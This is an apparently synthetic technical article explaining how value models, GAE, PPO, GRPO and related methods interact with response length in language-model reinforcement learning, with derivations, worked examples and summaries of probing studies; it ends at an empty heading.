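# Value models as predictors of response length in language model reinforcement learning

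## What a value model does in language model training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then tune it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some versions of this stage use an additional network, called the value model or critic, which estimates, from an unfinished answer, the score that the finished one will get.

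Length matters here because scores often correlate with it. A response that reaches the maximum length is cut off before it gives an answer, and hard problems tend to lead to long attempts. A value model, which estimates scores from partial text, could therefore learn something about how much text has been written and how much is still to come. Errors in its score estimates could in turn change how long the trained model's answers become.

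### Tokens as decisions

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a token-level formulation in which the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the only randomness comes from sampling from the policy. The response ends when the policy produces an end token or reaches the generation cap, the maximum number of tokens that the developers allow.

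The score comes only at the end of the response. For open-ended requests, it usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Its training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. When an answer is checkable, a verifier can provide the score instead. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20, where a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77.

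Many setups also charge the policy for drifting away from where it started. They keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty at every token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \quad \text{plus the final score } R \text{ at the last token.}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without it, the model's text loses coherence as training optimizes for the reward model's score. Training on verifiable problems often omits the penalty.

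The return $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where a discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Language model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. Lambert explains that the score applies to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit than late ones.

The value function is the average return from a given state if the policy carries on from there:

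$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t].$$

If the verifier gives 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty, the value of a partial response is the probability that it will end up correct. Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, because that would mean averaging over every possible continuation. The value model is a network that approximates it.

### From the score to the update

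At each token, the basic update, the policy gradient, multiplies the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, by a number that sets how strongly to push. The final score is a noisy choice for this number. On an easy prompt, nearly every response scores 1, so nearly every token would get the same upward push whether it helped or not.

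Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect anyway, removes much of this noise. It leaves the average update alone, for a simple reason. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

and multiplying every term by the same $b(s)$ still gives zero. The baseline may depend on anything in the text so far, including the token position, which is the number of response tokens already written. It may not in general depend on tokens still to come, a condition that Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) set out in *Le Critique*. The length that a particular response will turn out to have is thus off limits, though a forecast of it from the text so far is fine.

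The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the expected return before, so it is positive for tokens that turned out better than the policy's average choice. Value estimates give a quick way to approximate it, the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the estimated chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy writes a certain token, that token's TD error is −0.5. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into a weighted sum over the rest of the episode. They were training simulated robots to run and stand up, with networks of somewhat more than 10,000 parameters, but language model training took over the formula unchanged:

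$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The method's name is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own TD error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ every later error counts in full, and the sum collapses. Take the plain case of a single reward $R$ at the end, no KL penalty and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. For a response of $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, the terms are

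$$[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})] + \dots + [R - V(s_{T-1})].$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t).$$

The advantage is the final reward minus the value estimate at that point, and no other output of the value model enters into it.

A made-up response of four tokens shows the difference. The policy starts with a 60% chance of success, makes a mistake at the second token and gives a wrong answer, so $R = 0$.

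| Token | Value estimate before it | TD error (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.6 |
| 2, the slip | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.59 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| 4, the wrong answer | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the harmless first token gets as much blame as the slip, and only averaging over many responses corrects this. At $\lambda = 0$, the blame falls mostly on the slip if the value estimates are right. If they are wrong, any $\lambda$ below 1 can bias the update. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models.

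### How developers build and train a value model

A value model is usually a language model with a different output layer. The original layer turns the hidden state at each token (the network's internal activations) into probabilities for the next token. Its replacement, called a scalar head, turns the same hidden state into a single number, the value estimate. One pass over a response therefore gives a value estimate at every token.

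OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard of initializing the value model with the reward model's weights, and the later open project Tülu 3 did the same. Others start with the policy's weights from before reinforcement learning and add a randomly initialized output head. A copied reward model already outputs scores on the right scale, but a standard reward model is trained to score only complete responses, at their last token, and not partial ones.

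Training is ordinary regression. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the value model's loss is the squared difference between its output at each token and the return from that token on. In the plain case with one final reward, that return is the same number throughout:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \sum_t \left( V_\phi(s_t) - R \right)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the value model's own weights. A response with a correct answer supplies the target 1 at its first token, at its last and at all those between. The output that minimizes squared error is the average of the targets, so over many responses the estimate should settle near the true average reward for prefixes of that kind. Some implementations replace the raw return with a target that mixes in the value model's own later estimates, in the manner of GAE. Either way the target moves during training, because the average reward depends on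 the policy and the policy keeps changing.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it difficult to train a value model that is accurate at every token. The value model is also typically about as large as the policy.

### PPO and the methods without a value model

The best-known procedure that uses a value model is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, the policy starts each round by writing a batch of responses. The reward model or verifier scores them, the value model makes an estimate at every token, and GAE computes advantages from the scores and estimates. PPO then updates the policy with one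 or more gradient steps on that batch and updates the value model by regression.

After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the batch. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio $\rho_t$ of its new probability to its old one, and maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely. On the seven robotics tasks in the 2017 paper, this clipping raised the average normalized score from −0.39 to 0.82. It seems to matter much less for language models, where Ahmadian and colleagues found it active less than 5% of the time.

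PPO can require four large models in memory at once (policy, frozen reference, reward model and value model), and much of the field has looked for ways to drop the last of these. *DeepSeekMath* proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper's experiments, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

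$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where it no longer affects the advantage. It also divides each response's loss by the response's length, which itself affects response length. With GRPO, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems.

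REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language model training, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose six out of ten responses are correct. A wrong response gets an advantage of −0.67 under RLOO, because six of the other nine are correct. Under GRPO it gets −0.6 before the division and about −1.22 after it. Without the division, the two methods differ only by a constant factor.

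Neither method distinguishes between tokens within a response. The group average estimates the value only at the prompt, so in the four-token example the slip and the tokens around it would all get the same blame. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that little is lost, because a pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which already keeps the noise low. RLOO also beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. But Venkatraman and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model with $\lambda = 1$, found that an ordinary value model beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and did slightly worse than it on predicting program inputs and outputs.

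Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a reinforcement learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that the best policy under a given reward and KL penalty has a known form, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy as $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt $x$. When this expression replaces the score in the reward model's loss, the prompt term cancels because both responses in a pair share a prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, no value model and no new responses. This simpler method may perform worse than PPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two on the same data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, and PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across five datasets.

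### Three claims about length

A statement that value models track length can mean quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a value model predicts response length can mean that length is readable from the network's hidden states. Researchers test this by training a small model, called a probe, to predict a quantity such as the number of remaining tokens from those states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but leaves open whether the value model's output uses it. For example, if the scalar head computes $w \cdot h + c$ from a hidden state $h$, and the length information lies along a direction orthogonal to $w$, then changes in that information do not affect the value estimate.

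It can also mean that length affects the output, so that two prefixes get different value estimates because one is longer or has more of the response left to generate. This may be an error, but if long attempts fail more often, an accurate estimate should drop as a response gets longer. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the estimates with the rewards that such responses earn.

The claim with practical consequences is that the value model's output changes the length of the policy's responses. The best evidence for it would come from training runs that differ only in the value model, or in how heavily the advantages depend on it, and that end up with responses of different lengths. A skewed value estimate is not enough, because in the plain case above, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the estimate is only a baseline. Even if length badly distorts it, the average update is unchanged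 and only the noise increases. Growth in response length during training is not enough either, since a reward model that favours long answers can produce the same growth without a value model.

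## When a correct value estimate depends on length

A value estimate can vary with length and still be right, because length is often evidence of whether the answer will be correct. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 competition problems. The model's correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens, and its wrong ones averaged 11,519.

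The training setup can also make the return depend on length, so that two responses of equal quality get different returns. This happens when the reward model scores longer responses higher, when a KL penalty applies to every token, when the discount is below 1, or when responses cut off by a generation cap get no reward. In the formulas for these cases, $t$ is the token position, $T$ is the total response length and $T-t$ is the remaining length. Averages are over the policy's possible continuations from $s_t$.

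### A reward that pays for length

Suppose the score is a quality term $Q$ plus a bonus $c$ for every token, so that $R = Q + cT$. The correct value is then

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s_t] + c\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid s_t].$$

The length term in a correct value estimate depends on the expected total length of the response, which is the current token position plus the expected remaining length. While the response goes as forecast, each token raises the position by one and lowers the expected remaining length by one, so the length term stays constant. It jumps when a token changes the forecast, for instance when the policy starts to check its answer by another method.

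Some developers have deliberately added such a bonus. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reproduces a reward from earlier work that adds $L/L_{\max}$, the response's share of the maximum length, to the correctness score. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, each token would add 0.00025 to the reward. Reward models trained on preferences often contain an unintended length bonus.

The length term can also be a nonlinear penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, uses a penalty that is zero up to a threshold and then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum length. If the threshold is 6,000 tokens and the maximum is 8,000, a response that is certain to take 6,000 tokens loses nothing. A response with an even chance of taking 4,000 or 8,000 tokens has the same expected length but loses 0.5 on average. A correct value estimate must therefore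 reflect the spread of possible lengths as well as their average.

### A KL penalty on every token

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the return from step $t$ includes the penalties still to come:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \,\middle|\, s_t\right].$$

Penalties on earlier tokens do not appear, because the next token cannot change them. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses the same fact to drop them from the gradient. If the expected penalty is $\kappa$ at every token, the second term is $\kappa$ times the expected remaining length.

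For example, if $\beta$ is 0.05 and the average log ratio is 0.02, the penalty is 0.001 per token. When 300 more tokens are expected, the penalty lowers the value by 0.3, so if the expected score is 1, the correct estimate is 0.7. If the expected score is still 1 after another 200 tokens, 100 tokens are expected to remain and the correct estimate is 0.9. The estimate has risen by 0.2 only because fewer tokens remain.

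The size of this effect changes during training. At the first step the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so the penalty is zero whatever the remaining length. The penalty becomes nonzero as the policy drifts from the reference model, and the value model has to keep adjusting to it.

The KL penalty's effect on length also depends on whether developers add it to the reward or to the loss, as GRPO does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *A Comedy of Estimators*. In the loss version, the penalty's gradient at a token depends on the probabilities at that token, not on later penalties. The decision to keep writing is therefore not penalized for the extra tokens, and the value function has no KL term. This results from the penalty's placement, so a method that keeps the penalty in the reward still penalizes the extra tokens, even if it has no value model.

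### A discount below 1

With a single reward at the last token, the discounted value is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-t-1} R \mid s_t\right],$$

which depends on remaining length. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a certain success 300 tokens away is worth 0.74. In their survey, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that such a discount would create an implicit preference for short outputs.

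Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out how strong this preference is. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, and whose successful responses average $L$ tokens, the expected discounted reward from the start is about

$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The discount works like a small cost per token, but it only reduces the reward of successes. A response that scores 0 loses nothing by being long. If wrong answers score −1 instead, discounting even favours long failures, since it shrinks the punishment.

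A longer, more accurate method has the higher value only if the discount is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the accuracies and lengths being compared. For example, one method might be right 90% of the time in 100 tokens, and another 95% of the time in 300. At $\gamma = 0.999$ their values are about 0.82 and 0.70, so the less accurate method has the higher value. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ they are 0.89 and 0.92, so the more accurate one does. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, a discount close enough to 1 always selects the most accurate policy and uses length only to break ties.

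They tested this with GRPO, which has no value model. With discounting, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response to grade-school math problems fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, it fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy slipped from 64.8% to 64.6%. The researchers tried several discounts and reported the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy. In a separate test, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. Discounting can also change how a model reasons. In PPO runs for *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower discount factor on the correctness reward made the model quickly give up on approaches that did not soon lead to an answer.

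In their GRPO experiments, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by $\gamma$ raised to the number of reasoning tokens in the whole response, and assign this same return to every token. The estimates of a value model trained on this return would have to depend on the total number of reasoning tokens, including those the policy has already written.

### A generation cap

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and training cuts off every response at $C$ tokens. A cut-off response scores 0, so

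$$V(s_t) = P(T \le C \mid s_t)\; P(\text{correct} \mid T \le C,\, s_t).$$

Under a length cap $C$, the value at token $t$ depends on how likely the policy is to finish within the remaining $C - t$ tokens, so it can differ between positions even when the text so far is equally good. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and a line of reasoning will be correct 80% of the time when finished, its value is about 0.8 at token 2,000, where finishing is nearly certain. At token 7,500, with a 30% chance of finishing in time, its value is 0.24.

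Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in simulated robots and small games. They argue that the learner needs the time left as an input because the value depends on both the state and the time left. Without it, the learner can't distinguish states that differ only in time left, so its value estimate settles on an average that is wrong for most of them. In a pole-balancing task, PPO given the time left learned that the expected return declines as the limit approaches, while standard PPO learned a constant value estimate.

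A language model's value model can in principle count the tokens generated so far, because its input is the whole response up to that point. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough to know how much time remains when the limit never varies. But some training runs change the limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run for a family of reasoning models in which the cap on response length started at about 8,000 tokens and later doubled. After such a change, the same partial response has a different value, and a value model that does not receive the cap as an input has to relearn its estimates.

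The cap also changes the policy. At the start of a Skywork run, about 40% of responses hit the limit. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply. By the end of that stage, average length in tests with a 32,000-token limit had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, at similar accuracy. Skywork used group averages and no value model, so the push toward shorter responses came from the reward. Other developers use caps deliberately to shorten responses. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a method called ThinkPrune lowers the cap from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then to 2,048.

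If the length cap exists only to save computing time, developers may not want this pressure toward shorter responses. Skywork tried leaving cut-off responses out of both the update and the group average. More responses then reached the cap, and overall training accuracy fell. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise reports that response length grew faster when training ignored a larger share of cut-off responses.

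For time limits that are not part of the task, Pardo and colleagues also propose using the value estimate of the last state at a timeout instead of zero. For a language model, the value would then be the chance of success without a length cap. But if every response starts from the prompt and has the same fixed cap, the policy never writes past that cap, so no observed reward would correct the value estimates at the cut-off point.

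### What length dependence should look like

These formulas also predict how a correct estimate changes, on average, from one token to the next. With a single final reward and $\gamma = 1$, the current estimate must equal the expected next estimate, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t]$, where the final reward counts as the value after the last token. The estimate may jump in either direction, but it cannot rise or fall predictably. A KL penalty or a discount makes it drift steadily upward.

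| Source of the dependence | Correct value at $s_t$ | Relevant length | Expected change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus $c$ per token | $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s_t] + c\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid s_t]$ | Total length | None |
| KL charge $\kappa$ per token | $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[T-t \mid s_t]$ | Remaining length | Rises by $\kappa$ |
| Discount $\gamma$ | $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-t-1}R \mid s_t]$ | Remaining length | Rises by a factor of $1/\gamma$ |
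| Cap at $C$ tokens | $P(\text{correct and } T \le C \mid s_t)$ | Remaining length against $C-t$, so also token position | None |

Checking this against data by averaging the estimates at each token position can be misleading. Averages at late positions include only the responses that are still running, and these tend to be the ones less likely to succeed. The average estimate at token 7,000 can therefore be far below the average at token 100 without any error in the value model.

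### Why a baseline adds no push on average

When $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the value model is only a baseline, so even one that encodes length adds no average push towards long or short answers. Over a whole response, for any function $b$ of the state,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = 0.$$

At any single position the average is zero, because the next-token probabilities sum to 1. The varying number of terms in the sum does not change this, because $s_t$ determines whether the response is still running at position $t$, and we can set $b$ to zero once the response has ended. Every position then averages zero, and so does the sum. Schulman and colleagues prove a version in which $b$ may depend on all earlier states and actions.

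Suppose a faulty value model makes every advantage too high by 1. On average, this error doesn't favor longer responses, even though a long response gets hundreds of extra upward pushes and a short one only a few. Raising the probability of one token lowers the others, including the end token. If the end token has a 1% chance at some position, the policy continues in 99 cases out of 100, and each time the extra push lowers the end token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 0.01. In the remaining case the policy stops, and the push raises that logit by 0.99, which exactly cancels the 99 decreases.

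A baseline that used the response's final length would break this cancellation, because subtracting $cT$ from the reward penalizes length. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predict the baseline from the policy's hidden states, including those near the end of its reasoning. This could cause the same kind of problem, so they sample two responses per prompt and use the hidden states of each to predict the baseline for the other.

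### A choice between 100 and 300 tokens

In a simple example, a policy's first token decides, with equal probability, whether the response will have 100 tokens or 300. The reward is 1 plus 0.001 per token, so the short response earns 1.1 and the long one 1.3. The correct value is 1.2 before the first token, then becomes 1.1 or 1.3 and stays there for the rest of the response. An exact value model therefore gives the first token an advantage of −0.1 or +0.1 and every later token an advantage of 0.

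If the group is large, the group average gives a baseline of 1.2 at every token. All 100 tokens of a short response then get an advantage of −0.1, and all 300 tokens of a long one get +0.1. The long response's total effect on the update is not necessarily three times as large.

To check, let $z$ be the logit in favour of the long response, so that its probability is $\sigma(z)$ with $z = 0$. The derivative of the log probability with respect to $z$ is 0.5 for the long choice and −0.5 for the short one. The expected gradient at the first token is

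$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.5) = 0.05.$$

The expected gradient is the same under both methods, because both give the first token the same advantages. Under the group baseline, the later tokens add nothing on average, because their advantage is constant once the branch is fixed and the gradient of their log-probability averages to zero. Even a badly wrong value model would not change the expected gradient, because the push towards the longer answer comes entirely from the reward. If the model estimated 2.0 before the choice, the advantages would be −0.9 and −0.7, and the expected gradient would still be 0.05.

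The exact value model and the group average differ in how noisy the gradient is. With the exact value model, every sample gives the same gradient of 0.05. With the group average, later tokens add noise. Suppose each of them is also an even choice between two interchangeable words. Each then adds a random +0.05 or −0.05 to the gradient for its own choice. With 199 such tokens on average, the combined size of this noise is typically about 0.7, or 14 times the signal. Few of a real policy's choices are this even, so the noise is usually smaller.

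### Errors enter when λ is below 1

With a single final reward and $\gamma = 1$, the GAE formula rearranges to

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t-1} R + (1-\lambda) \sum_{k=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The last term is an ordinary baseline. The middle term, which vanishes at $\lambda = 1$, contains value estimates of later states. The current token influences which later states the response reaches and how many, so the proof does not cover these estimates. The update stays unbiased if the estimates are exact, as Schulman and colleagues show, but any errors in them become part of the advantage.

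Even a value error unrelated to length can change response length. Suppose the value model overestimates by 0.1 at every state. This offset cancels between neighbouring estimates in the TD errors, except at the last token, where the actual reward replaces the next estimate. The end token's advantage is therefore 0.1 too low, while at $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantage of a token 100 places earlier is only 0.0006 too low. Stopping therefore looks worse than continuing, so the policy learns to write longer responses. A constant underestimate teaches it to write shorter ones.

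This may help explain a result from Fatemi and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response scored −0.5, and its responses grew longer. They argue that PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 favours long responses when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive. Their proof does not establish this, because it compares the average loss of responses of different lengths, and adding a constant to every advantage changes the loss without changing the expected gradient.

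If the value estimate were correctly −0.5 everywhere, all the advantages would be zero. But a value model that starts near 0 overestimates by about 0.5, and at the usual $\lambda = 0.95$ this discourages the end token until the estimates become accurate. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the paper's loss also averages over response length, which has its own effects.

A value model that ignores length can also weaken a length preference that the reward really contains. In the example with 100 or 300 tokens, if the estimate stays at 1.2 throughout, the expected push towards the longer response is 0.05 at $\lambda = 1$, which is correct. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is only about 0.00016, because the reward signal decays almost completely before it reaches the first token. An exact value model gives 0.05 at any $\lambda$. If the length bonus is a flaw in the reward model, a more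 accurate value model will therefore pass more of it on to the policy.

### The exact result in real training code

Many implementations subtract the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The average acts almost like a constant baseline. Because it includes each token's own advantage, the cancellation is slightly inexact, but the error shrinks as the batch grows. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the batch's step but not its direction. Noise from a poor value model raises the standard deviation and so makes the steps smaller.

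GRPO's division by a separate standard deviation for each prompt has a larger effect, since it changes how much each prompt counts. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with batch-wide normalization while training a 7-billion-parameter model under a tight length cap. Responses became shorter with both. Accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but under batch-wide normalization it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length.

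The baseline's average contribution at each state remains zero when PPO makes repeated updates on the same responses and weights each token by its probability ratio. This no longer holds with clipping. Clipping removes a token from the update depending on the ratio and the sign of the advantage, and an error in the value estimate can flip that sign. Clipping affects few tokens, about 1% in the runs of Liu and colleagues. But many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to go with longer reasoning, so clipping may affect length more than its frequency suggests.

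The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before they retrain the value model on the new batch. If they retrained it first, the value model could fit the rewards of the same responses, and its estimates would then depend on later tokens. In the extreme case, every TD error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

Finally, a contribution that is zero on average is still nonzero in individual batches. For example, when the log ratio of the KL penalty goes directly into the loss, its expected gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline's is. Shah and colleagues trained two models this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at four penalty strengths each. Training still became unstable at two of the strengths for one model and at three for the other.

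## Remaining length in the hidden states of language models

Value models usually start from a language model's weights, so their hidden states initially match that model's. If a linear function of those states gives the number of tokens still to come, a linear scalar head could learn to predict remaining length with little training.

Choi and colleagues used linear regression to predict a prompt's average reward from a policy's hidden states and a few measures of the policy's uncertainty. The regression was often more accurate than a separately trained value model the size of the policy, but it had the advantage of using hidden states from a sampled response, which the value model did not receive.

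### Predicting the remaining tokens

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for remaining length in the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. The models responded to prompts from seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions: grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), multiple-choice problems (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts-1k) and trivia (TriviaQA). The other two contain instructions to count up to a number or down from it, which fix the length of the response. The researchers did not run Mistral on TriviaQA, which leaves 20 combinations of model and dataset.

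The researchers kept the models frozen. They joined the hidden states from all layers at each token of a response into one vector and trained a linear probe to predict the remaining length $T-t$ from that vector. The probe did not get the token position as a separate input.

They compared this probe with two simpler predictors. The constant-median baseline gives the same number at every token, the median remaining length in the test data. The countdown baseline uses another linear probe, on the last token of the prompt, to predict the total length, and then subtracts one for every token the model writes. For Llama, the average errors in tokens were:

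| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The per-token probe had a lower error than the constant median in all 20 combinations across the three models. Its error was lower than the countdown's by more than a token in 13 combinations, within a token of it in two, and higher in five. In a single run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the probe's error was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for the constant median, so the signal is not limited to small models.

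The hidden states contain much of the information about a response's length before the response begins. On the ordinary datasets, the prompt probe's error in predicting total length was 57% to 88% of the error from always predicting the median length. Some error is unavoidable because the policy samples its responses, so the same prompt can lead to different lengths. When Llama answered each GSM8K question ten times, a response typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine, while the prompt probe was off by 42. But a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, without hidden states, achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant median. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that in reasoning models, mostly from the Qwen family, a linear probe on the question's hidden states predicts how many reasoning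 tokens will follow.

A probe with thousands of inputs can sometimes fit almost anything, so Merzouk and colleagues trained two control probes on shuffled targets, using Llama's GSM8K responses. The error was 66.5 tokens when they shuffled the remaining counts across a batch and 67.6 when they shuffled them only within each response, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. Shuffling within a response keeps its overall length but breaks the link between a token and its count, so a probe can do no better than predict the response's average remaining count. The real probe's lower error therefore comes from following the count through the response, not just from distinguishing long responses from short ones.

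### Separating remaining length from position

Language models also encode token position. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the outputs of the second layer's attention correlate strongly with the generation step number. Within a response, each new token raises the position by one and lowers the remaining length by one. A probe could therefore predict remaining length better than the constant median by combining position with a length forecast from the prompt, without any information about how the response is going.

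The countdown baseline uses only a forecast from the prompt and the exact position. If the per-token probe predicts remaining length better, it is probably because the hidden states also reflect what the model has written so far, such as a sign that it has chosen a longer method.

This comparison isn't conclusive, because subtracting one per token is not the best way to update a forecast. For example, a prompt might lead to 100 or 300 tokens with equal probability, giving a forecast of 200. At token 150 the countdown predicts 50 remaining tokens, but every 100-token response has already ended, so 150 remain. A probe could learn this correction from the prompt and position alone, which may explain some of its lead over the countdown. Losing to the countdown also doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information, since the countdown is given the exact position and the probe has to recover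 it from the hidden states.

An experiment in *Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows more directly that remaining length depends on more than position. It replaced only the first token of partly written reasoning, keeping the prompt and position the same. A first token typical of longer reasoning made the rest of the reasoning longer, and one typical of shorter reasoning made it shorter. The experiment measured what the policy went on to write, but did not test what a probe can recover.

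The evidence is weaker for long responses. Merzouk and colleagues capped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded every response that reached the cap, because its true length was unknown. On OpenThoughts-1k, this removed 31% of Llama's test responses and 37.5% of its training responses. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies much longer reasoning, but it predicts the fraction of the reasoning that is already complete rather than the remaining length. Linear probes could recover this fraction, though less well when the reasoning was longer.

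### What happens at "Wait"

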